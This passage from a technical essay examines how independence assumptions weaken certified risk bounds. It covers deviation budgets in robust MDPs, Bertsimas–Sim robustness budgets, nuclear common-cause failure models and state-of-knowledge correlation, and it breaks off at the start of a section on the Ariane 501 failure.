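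The δ + q bound shows how good monitoring would have to be. Suppose δ = 0.001, q = 0.02, and monitoring exposes a false assumption before it causes harm 90% of the time. The chance that the set misses the truth without anyone noticing in time is then at most 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003, three times the stated δ. To bring this bound within 10% of δ, monitoring would have to expose 99.5% of false assumptions in time, including those nobody thought of when designing the monitor.

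## Limits on how many states may be wrong at once

A deviation budget is an upper limit, set in advance, on how many states may differ from the nominal model. It is used to avoid the pessimism of rectangular sets. The usual argument for such a budget assumes independent errors, which the coverage of separate intervals doesn't require. This is the easiest independence assumption to find in safety certificates because it appears as the premise of a theorem.

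### The Lightning Does Not Strike Twice model

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, gave each state s its nominal probabilities P⁰(s) and an uncertainty set U(s) around them, as in a rectangular model. They then added one constraint, that at most D states may depart from their nominal values:

U_D = all models P in U for which P(s) ≠ P⁰(s) in at most D states.

The set contains only the nominal model when D = 0 and is the full rectangular set when D equals the number of states.

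Suppose the delivery robot's developers worry about loose tiles, any of which could raise the slip probability in its cell from 0.001 to as much as 0.01. A rectangular set allows loose tiles in all ten cells, so the worst-case fall rate is 9.6%. A budget that allows at most two cells to deviate lowers the worst case to 1 − 0.999⁸ × 0.99², or 2.8%. But on the polished stone floor, the robot falls on 9.6% of trips because the slip probability is 0.01 in all ten cells, a case that the rectangular set includes and the budget excludes.

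To choose D, Mannor and colleagues prove the following. Suppose the states deviate independently, state s with probability α(s). Let m be the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of deviating states, and let L = ln(1/δ). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviating states is at most

D = m + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)).

With 1,000 states, α = 0.01 for each and δ = 10⁻⁶, m is 10 and L is 13.8, so D is about 31.9. A certificate that allows for 31 bad states out of 1,000 then covers the truth with a stated probability of 99.9999%.

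The formula is what Bernstein's inequality gives for a count N of independent events:

P(N ≥ m + t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2m + 2t/3)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the theorem's allowance above the mean. The proof of the inequality uses the average of e^(λN) for a positive number λ. If the states are independent, this average is a product with one factor per state, which makes large values of N so improbable. The resulting cap of 31 is slightly higher than necessary. The exact binomial probability of more than 31 deviations is about two in 100 million, and a cap of 28 would meet the target.

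### A misconception that reaches every state

Now suppose there is a 0.001 probability that a single misconception makes all 1,000 states deviate. Otherwise, each state deviates independently with probability 0.00901, which keeps its overall probability at 0.01 and the expected number of deviating states at 10. But the number of deviating states now exceeds 31 with probability at least 0.001, which is a thousand times the stated δ.

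A bigger budget doesn't help, because any cap below 1,000 fails whenever the model contains the misconception, and a cap of 1,000 gives the rectangular set again. Checking earlier models may not help much either. If the developers checked 100 earlier models of the same kind, they would find about ten bad states in a typical one, as the theorem's premise suggests, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 would contain the misconception.

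Mannor and colleagues motivate their model by saying that in practice the correlation between states is often "weak, or even completely independent". The theorem covers only complete independence, and its guarantee can fail even when correlation is weak. In the example, the correlation between any two states' deviations is about 0.1, which a nuclear engineer would call a beta factor of 10%. An all-or-nothing misconception like this one would add no more than 10⁻⁶ to the probability of exceeding the budget only if the correlation were about 0.0001 or less, and it is hard to imagine data that could establish a correlation that low.

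Markov's inequality gives a limit without any assumption about dependence. Because the expected number of deviations is 10, the probability of 32 or more is at most 10/32, or about 31%. The probability reaches this limit if, for example, a shared fault hits 32 randomly chosen states on 31% of occasions. All 1,000 states could deviate together with probability 0.01, so no cap below 1,000 can guarantee a failure probability under 1%.

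The certified bound on harm applies only within the budget, so cases outside it have no bound. How much this matters depends on how low the risk needs to be. For a robot with a certified fall rate of 2.8%, an extra 0.1% of unbounded cases raises the average risk to at most 2.9%. For a system that is supposed to cause a disaster less than once in a million uses, the same 0.1% could allow a disaster as often as once in a thousand uses.

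As with coverage, the developers could keep the budget and report δ + q, where q is the probability they assign to a misconception. With q = 0.001, raising the cap from 24 states to 31 lowers this sum only from 0.002 to 0.001.

If the developers know which states share a cause, they can count causes instead of states. Suppose the 1,000 states fall into 50 groups of 20, each group has its own floor covering, and the model is wrong about each covering independently with probability 0.01. Applied to the groups, the theorem gives a budget of 11 groups, or 220 states, for the same δ. That is seven times the original budget, although the expected number of bad states hasn't changed. The new budget still doesn't account for any cause that affects all 50 groups.

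### Deviations fixed in advance or chosen along the way

Mannor and colleagues study two versions of the model. In the non-adaptive version, nature picks the deviating states before the system starts and keeps them fixed, and the decision maker never sees which they are. In the adaptive version, nature knows the system's current state at each step and decides whether to use one of its allowed deviations. The decision maker sees each deviation after it happens.

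Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. Each corridor has a nominal fall risk of 0.1%, which rises to 1% if the corridor deviates from the nominal model, and the budget allows one deviation. With non-adaptive nature, the deviating corridor is fixed in advance, so the worst-case fall risk is the average of 1% and 0.1%, or 0.55%. With adaptive nature, the deviation can depend on which corridor the robot enters, so the worst case is 1%.

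The adaptive version is more pessimistic but much easier to solve. In the non-adaptive one, deciding whether any policy meets a required worst-case level is NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set is just a line segment between two points. It becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. The adaptive version needs only a counter. If V(s, d) is the worst-case probability of harm from state s with d deviations left, then

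V(s, d) = min over a of max { Σ P⁰(s, a)(s′)V(s′, d), max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′, d − 1) }.

The first term inside the braces is the result if nature does not deviate at that state, and the second is the result if it uses a deviation there. When d = 0, only the first term remains. For a slow robot at the first cell, with nature having two deviations left, working back from the lift gives the same 2.8% as before.

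In this version, the budget counts the steps at which the model deviates, so two deviations at the same state use two units. The theorem that justifies the budget has the same formula and assumes that the model deviates independently at different steps. A cause that lasts for many steps violates this assumption, just as a misconception about many states does.

Both budgets also count a tiny departure from the nominal model as a full deviation. This makes them a poor fit for estimated probabilities, since almost every estimate is slightly wrong. Mannor and colleagues therefore add a version that allows fractional deviations. If the nominal slip probability is 0.001 and the upper limit is 0.01, a true value of 0.0019 is a tenth of the way to the limit and uses a tenth of a unit of the budget.

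The guarantee for fractional deviations also requires them to be independent. Over 1,000 steps with an average deviation of 0.01, the budget for δ = 10⁻⁶ is again 31.9. A friction error that moved every step 5% of the way to its limit, from 0.001 to 0.00145, would use 50, even though no single step would look badly wrong.

### k-rectangular sets and what the decision maker must see

The counter works because past deviations affect the future only through how many more are allowed. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) generalises this. If the decision maker learns the true probabilities at some states, the set of probabilities still possible for a group of other states is called a conditional projection. The uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for every group, at most k different conditional projections can arise.

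An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because knowledge about one state never narrows the possibilities at another. A budget of K deviations has k = K + 1, one for each number of deviations that may remain, from 0 to K. If the corridor has one of two known floors, k is 3, since the decision maker may know that it is the first, know that it is the second, or not know yet. But if friction can take any value in an interval, each value leaves a different set of possibilities, and no finite k is enough.

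To solve such a model, the developers label each state with which of the k sets currently applies. This multiplies the number of states by at most k, and the robust Bellman recursion then works as usual. With 1,000 states and a budget of 31, there are at most 32,000 labelled states.

This class is much better suited to misconceptions than a plain budget. Grand-Clément notes that unions and intersections of such sets stay in the class, so the developers can write down "concrete or polished stone, with at most two loose tiles on either", provided they have thought of polished stone. Suppose polished stone raises the slip probability to only 0.003 and a loose tile raises it to 0.01. The worst case is then 1 − 0.997⁸ × 0.99², or 4.3%, compared with 9.6% for the rectangular set. If polished stone were as slippery as a loose tile, the worst case would be 9.6% with or without the budget.

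Unions can also take a lot of computation. A union of ten rectangular sets may need k as high as 1,023, one label for each combination of sets that could remain after the observations rule out the others. Grand-Clément adds that the method applies to problems of finite length in which the system visits each state at most once, and that it is unclear how to extend it further.

A more serious limitation is that the decision maker has to know the transition probabilities that nature chose, which Grand-Clément calls a radical difference from other models. In an ordinary robust MDP, a policy reacts only to the states and actions so far. A robot would usually cross a cell safely whether its chance of slipping was 0.001 or 0.01, so it learns almost nothing from a safe crossing about which probability nature chose and can't keep the counter.

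Mannor and colleagues identify two situations in which the decision maker can tell that a deviation has occurred. In the first, there is an external signal, such as a storm that a helicopter pilot can see or a market crash that an investor notices. In the second, the deviation produces outcomes that hardly ever occur under the nominal model. Their example is a shop that expects ten customers a day and occasionally gets a rush of 20. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 10, a day with 20 or more customers has a probability of about 0.35%, so the shopkeeper can count every such day as a deviation and raise the limit on deviations by one or two to cover false alarms.

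Observing the counter matters less if the developers only want to certify a policy they have already chosen. If that policy ignores the counter, the recursion without the minimum over actions still bounds its risk against adaptive nature. The robot's 2.8% is a bound of this kind. By ignoring the counter, the robot loses the ability to drive faster once nature has used up its budget.

### The price of robustness

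*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, traces the idea of limiting deviations to Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), they considered a decision with a linear constraint whose coefficients are uncertain, such as a limit on total energy use. Each coefficient can differ from its estimate by up to a known amount. Protecting against the worst value of every coefficient sacrifices performance, so they require the constraint to hold when any Γ of the coefficients take their worst values. If Γ is not a whole number, its fractional part lets one more coefficient move part of the way to its worst value.

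If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of violating a constraint with n uncertain coefficients is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

Suppose a robot covers 1,000 corridor segments between charges, and each segment uses an estimated 1 watt-hour, give or take 0.1. The estimated total is 1,000 watt-hours, and the worst case is 1,100. For δ = 10⁻⁶, Γ = √(2 × 1,000 × 13.8), or about 166, so the developers need a battery of only 1,017 watt-hours, with a reserve of 1.7% instead of 10%.

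The derivation of the bound starts by dividing each error by its maximum size, which gives a number ηᵢ between −1 and 1. With equal terms, the battery runs out if the sum of the ηᵢ exceeds Γ. For a symmetric error in this range, the average of e^(θηᵢ) is at most e^(θ²/2) for any θ. Because the errors are independent, these averages can be multiplied, so the sum exceeds Γ with probability at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). Setting θ = Γ/n gives the formula.

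Now suppose cold weather affects every segment equally, so that all 1,000 errors share a single value, uniform between −1 and 1. Each error on its own is still symmetric. The battery runs out whenever the shared value exceeds 166/1,000, which has probability (1 − 0.166)/2, or about 0.42, rather than the one in a million the developers promised.

Even if only half of each error is shared and the other half is independent, the probability is still about 0.33. If only a tenth is shared, the probability stays below one in a million, because the shared part can contribute at most 100 to the sum, and the bound of 166 is nine standard deviations of the sum when the errors are independent and uniform. A budget of this type can therefore absorb a small common bias, but developers can't tell from the formula how small it has to be.

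The tolerance shrinks proportionally as models grow, because Γ increases only with the square root of n. At 100,000 coefficients and the same δ, Γ is about 1,660, or 1.7% of the total. A common bias of 2% of the allowed error would then be enough to violate the constraint, whereas the smaller problem could tolerate 16%. Large models therefore gain the most over worst-case protection, but their guarantees also rely most on the independence assumption.

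*Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) points out that the budgeted set is one of several classical sets whose guarantees assume independent parameters. Ellipsoidal sets are another. The simplest ellipsoidal set is a ball, like the one that cut the corners off the delivery robot's box.

### When a budget is justified

Mannor and colleagues mainly argue that using a rectangular set means preparing for an event that almost never happens, and that the resulting caution worsens performance. They tested this in a simulated shop that orders stock daily for 100 days and can hold 20 items. Each day, independently of the others, there is a small probability that a rush of 20 customers arrives. Over 100,000 runs for each of three rush probabilities, a policy with a budget near the expected number of rushes did about as well as the best policy for the true probability. A policy that ignored rushes and one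 that prepared for a rush every day both did worse.

This is good evidence that budgets work when the premise holds, because the simulation drew the rushes exactly as the theorem requires. If the probability of a rush is 5% a day, the theorem gives a budget of 15 for δ = 0.001. Suppose the rushes instead come from a festival that fills the shop for 20 consecutive days in one 100-day period out of four. The average is still 5% a day, but the shop exceeds its budget in 25% of periods. Storms and market crashes, the paper's examples of visible deviations, are more like the festival, because a storm covers several legs of a helicopter's route and a crash hits most of a portfolio.

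They also argue that their approach, unlike Bayesian methods, requires no information about probability distributions. That is true of computing the policy once D is fixed, but choosing D by the theorem requires a deviation probability for every state and the assumption that errors are independent, which is a strong claim about their joint distribution.

Some situations support that claim. If tiles work loose through ordinary wear, in a building where inspectors have recorded how often and where this happens, the failures may be close to independent. The claim would be less convincing for tiles that one contractor laid in one week with a bad batch of adhesive.

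A budget can also rest on a physical limit, and then it needs no probabilities. If a corridor has only two removable floor panels, at most two cells can have a missing panel, however strongly the causes are correlated. Similarly, an attacker may have the equipment to jam only two radio channels. The certificate then depends on the limit being correct, which an auditor can check. The limit covers only missing panels or jammed channels, so a wrong friction value still needs its own allowance in every cell.

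## Common-cause failure models in nuclear risk assessment

Redundant safety layers and deviation budgets both require an estimate of how often one cause produces several failures. Nuclear engineers have tried to measure this from operating records. A reactor has two or more pumps for jobs that one pump could do, and several diesel generators in case the grid fails. If each pump fails to start on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two pumps fail together once in a million demands and four pumps once in a trillion.

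Real pumps fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Event counts in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show that US plants had 69 events between 1997 and 2020 in which one cause disabled every component of a redundant group. Analysts recognised such common-cause failures as a major source of risk soon after they began doing probabilistic risk assessments, which combine the failure probabilities of individual parts into a probability of reactor damage. From 1988 onwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published procedures for including common-cause failures in these assessments. Analysts still multiply the probabilities of failures that have separate causes, but they now add terms for failures that share a cause.

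### Root causes and coupling factors

The root cause of a failure is the most basic reason why the component failed. A coupling factor is something several components share that exposes them all to the same cause. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from an NRC manual in which a pump fails because of high humidity. Maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly, and a steam leak then made the room humid. If the same staff had serviced a second pump in the same room, that pump would probably have failed too, and the staff and the room would be the coupling factors.

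Engineers can prevent a joint failure by removing either its cause or the coupling factor. Better sealing would deal with the cause, while moving the second pump to another room would remove a coupling factor but leave the first pump as vulnerable as before. The US industry standard for risk assessment lists four coupling factors: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance.

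### Beta factors and Greek letters

The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s, splits the total failure probability Q of a component into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that fail every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that affect only this one. For two pumps,

P(both fail) = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ.

If Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.8 in a million and the second is 100 in a million, so the pumps fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. For small Q, β is almost equal to the correlation ρ between the two failures, and this formula gives nearly the same answer as the earlier one with ρ.

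In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always disables the whole group, so with three pumps the first term becomes a cube but the second is still βQ. Adding a third pump therefore barely lowers the calculated probability that all the pumps fail.

The multiple Greek letter model removes this assumption. For a group of three, β is the probability that the cause of a component's failure also fails at least one of its partners. A second parameter, γ, is the probability that a cause which has reached one partner reaches the other as well. Writing Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ for the probabilities that a cause fails one, two or three particular components and no others,

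Q₁ = (1 − β)Q

Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q

Q₃ = βγQ.

The half is there because a cause that fails a pump and one partner may reach either of the two partners. All three pumps can fail from three separate causes, from one cause that fails a pair while the remaining pump fails by itself, or from one cause that fails them all. There are three possible pairs, so

P(all three fail) = Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃.

With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, this comes to about 50 in a million, which is half the beta-factor value and 50,000 times the value under independence. Each additional component in the group requires one more parameter.

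The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, reports that plant owners have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with the Greek letter model. The handbook still recommends the beta-factor model for cases with little data.

### Shock models

Shock models describe the shared cause itself. In the binomial failure rate model, a shock such as a flood or a voltage surge occurs with probability μ on each demand, and each component fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a shock fails k particular components out of m and spares the rest is

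μpᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

An extended version adds lethal shocks, which occur with probability ω and fail every component. Together, the two kinds of shock fail all m components with probability μpᵐ + ω.

Suppose each pump fails on one demand in 1,000, and a tenth of these failures come from a shared cause. The next table compares the beta-factor model with a shock model with p = 0.5 and no lethal shocks.

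| Number of pumps | Joint failures per million demands if independent | With β = 0.1 | With shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 101 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 100 | 13 |

In the shock model, each additional pump halves the risk because it has an even chance of surviving the shock. If lethal shocks occurred on one demand in 100,000, they would add 10 to every number in the last column, and further pumps would then help very little.

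The earlier example compared two cases in which five safety layers had the same pairwise correlation, one with p = 0.32 and one with a lethal shock. The model's weakness is that it assumes components survive or fail independently after a shock. A flood that rises past one pump, for example, has probably reached the pump beside it, so their failures may not be independent.

### Alpha factors and a pair of pumps

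The NRC's own plant models use alpha factors, which analysts can calculate directly from counts of events. If nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components of a group fail from one cause, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

An alpha factor is a fraction of events, whereas β is a fraction of one component's failures. If one cause disables both pumps in 11 of 1,000 failure events at pairs of pumps, α₂ is 0.011.

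To get probabilities, analysts combine the alpha factors with Q. If plants test the components of a group at different times (staggered testing), the probability that one cause fails k particular components is

Qₖ = αₖQ / C(m − 1, k − 1),

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 partners that fail along with a given component. For two pumps it equals 1, so Q₁ = α₁Q and Q₂ = α₂Q.

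Ma and colleagues give α₂ = 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. If each pump fails on one demand in 1,000,

P(both fail) = (0.9893 × 0.001)² + 0.0107 × 0.001 ≈ 1.17 × 10⁻⁵.

If the pumps failed independently, the probability of both failing to start would be 10⁻⁶, about one-twelfth of the model's result. The shared-cause term makes up 92% of that result, although only about one failure event in 93 involves both pumps. Once one pump has failed to start, the other fails with probability 0.0117 instead of 0.001.

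The result depends on how plants test their pumps. Suppose a plant tests both pumps on the same day each month. A common-cause failure then shows up as two failed tests. If the plant instead tests one pump at a time, and checks the other only after a failure, the same event counts as one failed test and the plant has twice as many occasions on which to discover it. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give the formula for simultaneous tests, which for two pumps is

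Q₂ = 2α₂Q / (α₁ + 2α₂).

With the same α₂, this nearly doubles the shared-cause term, to 2.12 × 10⁻⁵, and the pumps fail together about 22 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An analyst who borrows an alpha factor without checking the testing scheme can misestimate the shared-cause term by about a factor of two.

### Components outside the group

Alpha factors apply within a common-cause component group, a set of similar components that analysts expect to share causes of failure. NRC models usually limit a group to redundant components in one system of one reactor. The calculation still treats failures in different groups as independent unless the analyst links them in some other way.

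The handbook acknowledges that putting different kinds of equipment in separate groups can make the risk look too low. For example, some plants have extra diesel generators for a complete loss of power, which the models generally group separately from the ordinary emergency generators, although the same people may maintain both. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pump packing failed on both an electric and a steam-driven feedwater pump, even though the two had different drives to avoid failing together. The handbook still advises against adding a separate term for parts that such pumps share, because with so little data the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit.

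Analysts have more evidence about links between neighbouring reactors. A preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 found that about 10% involved similar components at more than one reactor. Until better estimates are available, analysts following the handbook multiply the ordinary alpha factors by 0.1 for such components. If the two pumps in the example belonged to different reactors and could back each other up, the shared-cause term would fall to 1.07 × 10⁻⁶, and the pumps would fail together about twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. This seems a reasonable compromise between ignoring the link, which would give a ratio of 1, and treating the pumps as part of the same system, which would give 12.

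### From incident reports to parameters

To estimate alpha factors, analysts have to read incident reports and decide whether the failures shared a single cause. US plants report equipment failures to an industry database and more serious events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory codes the common-cause events for the NRC.

Many events don't fit a simple category. Suppose one pump fails to start, and its partner starts but vibrates so badly that it might have stopped within the hour. An analyst may count this as half an event with one failure and half an event with two. These weights, called an impact vector, depend on how badly each component was damaged, how close together the failures were and how likely it is that they shared a cause. The counts in the formulas can therefore be fractions.

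An event may also come from a group with a different number of components. To use a failure of two pumps at a two-pump plant in a model of a four-pump plant, analysts have to judge whether the two extra pumps would have failed as well. The highest recommended value for the parameter that represents this judgment was 0.85 until 2003, when a review found that value very conservative and reduced it to 0.50.

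Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) describe the checks on event coding in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*. Two analysts examine each event, a risk analyst reviews the results for consistency, and outside experts do the final review. They add that the coding still depends on engineering judgement, because analysts can interpret the same report differently.

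Few types of component have enough events for a direct estimate, so analysts start from a prior distribution based on a wider set of equipment and update it with the records for the component in question. For a pair, the updated estimate is

α₂ = (a₂ + n₂) / (a₁ + a₂ + n₁ + n₂),

where a₁ and a₂ act as imaginary counts contributed by the prior.

Suppose the prior is equivalent to 50 failure events, one of which was a joint failure of both components. If the records show 200 further failures, none of them joint, the estimate is 1/250, or 0.004. A prior equivalent to half a joint failure in 50 events would give 0.002. When no common-cause events are recorded, halving the prior value halves the estimate, however many single failures there are.

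The current parameters use a single prior for all equipment. Ma and colleagues recommend separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment, because alpha factors can differ drastically between kinds of component. The new priors lower the estimates for pumps by about 10–70%. If that range applied to the pumps in the example, α₂ would be between 0.0032 and 0.0096, and joint failure would still be about 4 to 11 times as likely as independence implies, which is a wide range for a component with decades of records.

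Another weakness is that analysts use some events twice. The generic prior comes from events in 1997–2015 and the update from events in 2006–2020, so events from 2006–2015 count in both. The overlap probably matters less for any one type of component, since the prior also includes events from all the other types, but it makes the estimates look somewhat more certain than they are.

### Parameters for each cause

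Alpha factors are also used to assess how much risk a plant ran because of a fault that inspectors found. In the NRC's experience, the increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the assessed risk. In the example, the failure of one pump raises the other's calculated failure probability almost twelvefold.

After one pump fails, plant owners often test the second and find that it works. NRC analysts give no credit for the passed test, because the second pump will usually work even when a shared cause is possible. They also want to know what the fault could have done, which a successful start does not show.

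Owners have a stronger objection to how the probability rises. The ordinary alpha factor averages over every cause in the database. If a pump failed because of a design error, they argue, the calculation should not include failures caused by bad weather or careless maintenance.

The causal alpha-factor model tries to meet this objection by counting events separately for each cause. If nₖ,ᵢ is the number of events in which cause i fails exactly k components, and nᵢ is the total number of failure events from that cause, then

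αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nᵢ.

Ma and colleagues presented results at a conference in Pittsburgh in July 2026. Their figures for motor-driven pumps that fail to start include three causes with values above the average:

| Cause of the failure | α₂ | Both pumps fail in about |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.0107 | 1 failure event in 93 |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 0.0152 | 1 in 66 |
| Human action or procedure | 0.0194 | 1 in 52 |
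| Environment | 0.0347 | 1 in 29 |

The overall value averages the values for the separate causes, weighted by how many failures each cause produces. The model has two more groups, one for causes inside the component, such as wear, and one for other and unknown causes. Together these groups must average less than 0.0107 to bring the overall value down. This makes sense physically, since a bearing usually wears out by itself, while heat or debris reaches everything nearby.

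An average can therefore be too high or too low for a particular cause. For an environmental failure, the ordinary alpha factor understates the chance of a joint failure by a factor of three. But the separate values are useful only if analysts can identify the cause.

### One cause for each event

Wishart and colleagues doubt that they can. The database allows only one cause per event and usually records the proximate cause, the condition that most obviously led to the failure. In the humid pump room, that would be the environment, although the failure also required a badly sealed cabinet and a steam leak. The leak itself might have come from a manufacturing flaw, wear or a loose flange.

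Wear is a particularly doubtful cause. Plants inspect and replace equipment so that it does not wear out in service, so a worn part that fails is probably also a sign of poor maintenance or design. But the database groups such failures with causes inside the component, which usually have low alpha factors.

The coding is also inconsistent. The database has one record for each common-cause event and separate records for the component failures within it, and these can disagree. For one event, the event record gives the cause as an installation error, while both component records give it as an inadequate procedure. The cause would then count as design in the event record and as human action in the component records.

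Failures with unknown causes bias the alpha factor. The database has only two common-cause events with an unknown cause, compared with 437.6 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues think the more likely reason is that analysts investigate joint failures more thoroughly and so find a cause for them, not that failures from unknown causes rarely spread. This is a convincing objection to taking the counts literally, because the alpha factor then depends on how thoroughly analysts investigate as well as on how the equipment fails.

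They suggest allowing each event to have several weighted causes. For example, if a part wore out and maintenance staff should have noticed, component and maintenance would each get a weight of one half. They admit this would require substantial recoding of the database, including the single failures.

Some shared causes may not belong in alpha factors. For failures due to extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake, α₂ is 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. The current method spreads such failures over all demands as if they were random. Wishart and colleagues want analysts to represent the debris as an event in the plant model and work out which pumps it would disable. This is similar to adding "wet" and "dry" to the delivery robot's states.

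The NRC handbook generally advises against using causal alpha factors, except in some limited sensitivity tests. Besides the trouble with coding, it notes that the values reflect only causes that have already produced failures. The value for design may therefore be low even if a rare design error would disable every pump. Ordinary alpha factors have the same limitation, which matters most for rare misconceptions that have not yet caused a recorded failure.

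### Fewer events to learn from

US plants now have far fewer common-cause failures than they did in the 1990s, which is good for safety but makes the parameters harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues give the following counts, in which a complete event is one that fails the whole group:

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
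| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period covers only four years, but the annual rate still fell by a factor of ten. Alpha factors did not necessarily fall by the same amount, because an alpha factor is a ratio and would stay the same if single failures also became ten times rarer.

Two complete events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If such events occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number in those four years runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. Analysts must also divide the events by type of equipment (pumps, valves, generators and others), by way of failing and, in the causal model, by five groups of causes, which leaves few or no events in most categories.

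Wishart and colleagues measure the effect with the error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile of an uncertain quantity to its median. About a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. They propose replacing every entry above 20 with an expert estimate. That would at least make the judgement explicit, although experts have seen no more complete failures than the database records.

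Ma and colleagues conclude that estimation will need new methods. The current method uses a moving 15-year window, so the update planned for 2026 will use data from 2011–2025 and leave out earlier years, which had more events. A longer window would include more events but would describe plants as they were before two decades of improvements. Shared software faults need separate treatment because they can disable equipment in several systems at once.

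### Uncertain failure rates

The calculations so far treated each pump's failure probability of 0.001 as known. In practice, analysts estimate it from the records of many similar pumps and use the same estimate for both pumps in a pair. If the estimate is too low for one pump, it is probably too low for the other. In *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan pointed out that this shared uncertainty raises the average probability of a joint failure, even if the pumps fail independently. Risk analysts call this effect state-of-knowledge correlation.

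Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that pumps of a certain make fail on 0.05% of demands, and a 10% chance that they fail on 0.55%. The average failure rate is 0.1%, and squaring it gives one joint failure of two pumps in a million demands. But the probability of a joint failure is 0.0005² if the pumps are good and 0.0055² if they are bad. The weighted average of these is 3.25 in a million, and most of it comes from the unlikely case in which both pumps are bad.

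In general, if λ is the shared failure probability and the pumps fail independently once λ is known, the joint probability is λ². Averaging over the analyst's uncertainty gives

E[λ²] = E[λ]² + Var(λ).

An analyst who squares the average leaves out the variance. The same mistake occurs in a simulation that draws a separate value of λ for each pump instead of one value for both.

Risk analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of λ is normally distributed with some standard deviation σ. An error factor of 10 means that the 95th percentile is ten times the median, so σ = ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. For n components that share the rate,

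E[λⁿ] / E[λ]ⁿ = exp[n(n − 1)σ² / 2].

Multiplying the average rates therefore underestimates the mean joint probability about 7-fold (e¹·⁹⁶) for two components and about 360-fold (e⁵·⁸⁸) for three, even without any common-cause event. With an error factor of 3, the ratios would be only 1.6 and 3.8.

The factor of 360 depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. For three components, half of the mean joint probability comes from values of λ more than 134 times the average, and the analyst gives those values a chance of only about one in 75,000. Nobody can estimate such a small chance from failure records, and a distribution with a slightly thinner tail would give a much smaller factor. For two components, half of the mean comes from values with a combined chance of about one in 390, so the factor of 7 is more trustworthy.

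### Shared events and shared ignorance

Humidity can make pumps in the same room fail together, and a long enough record from one plant would show this. If the pumps are of an unfamiliar make, the analyst's uncertainty about how reliable that make is also links their estimated failure probabilities. The plant's record would never show this second link, because it exists only in the analyst's uncertainty.

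More testing reduces shared ignorance. For the analyst who gives a 10% chance that the pumps are bad, that chance falls below 0.1% if a pump of that make starts on 1,000 demands in a row. The mean joint probability is then only 7% above the square of the average, whereas before the tests it was more than three times the square. The same 1,000 demands would provide almost no information about shared events, since with α₂ = 0.0107 a common-cause failure of two ordinary pumps happens about once in 93,000 demands.

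Moving the second pump to another room removes an event that could disable both pumps, but leaves the analyst just as uncertain about the make's failure rate. Buying the second pump from a different manufacturer may help with both problems, because the two makes are less likely to share a design error and their failure rates are no longer the same unknown number.

Pooling records from several plants can make differences in pump quality look like common-cause failures. Suppose 90% of the plants in a database have the good pumps, 10% have the bad ones, and no plant ever has a common-cause failure. The pooled records would still contain 3.25 joint failures per million demands, while squaring the average failure probability predicts one. An analyst who fitted a beta factor to these totals would attribute the excess to shared events. The nuclear method should avoid most of this error because analysts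 count an event as common-cause only if the report points to a shared cause, but its accuracy depends on how well they classify the events.

An analyst who faces both problems can include both in one formula. If α₂ is known and Q is uncertain,

mean P(both fail) = α₁² E[Q²] + α₂ E[Q].

For the two pumps, with an average Q of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, the first term is 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is 1.07 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 1.76 × 10⁻⁵, about 18 times the value under independence. Uncertainty about Q does not change the second term because a single shared event fails both pumps, and the probability of that event depends on the average of Q, not the average of Q².

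## Design errors shared by redundant aerospace and software systems

A spare pump protects a plant against wear, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time, but not against a wrong requirement, which engineers build into every copy. If a design error makes one copy fail on some demand, all identical copies fail on that demand. Such errors are the closest engineering counterpart of a misconception in a world model.

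### The loss of Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, an active unit and a backup with identical hardware and software.

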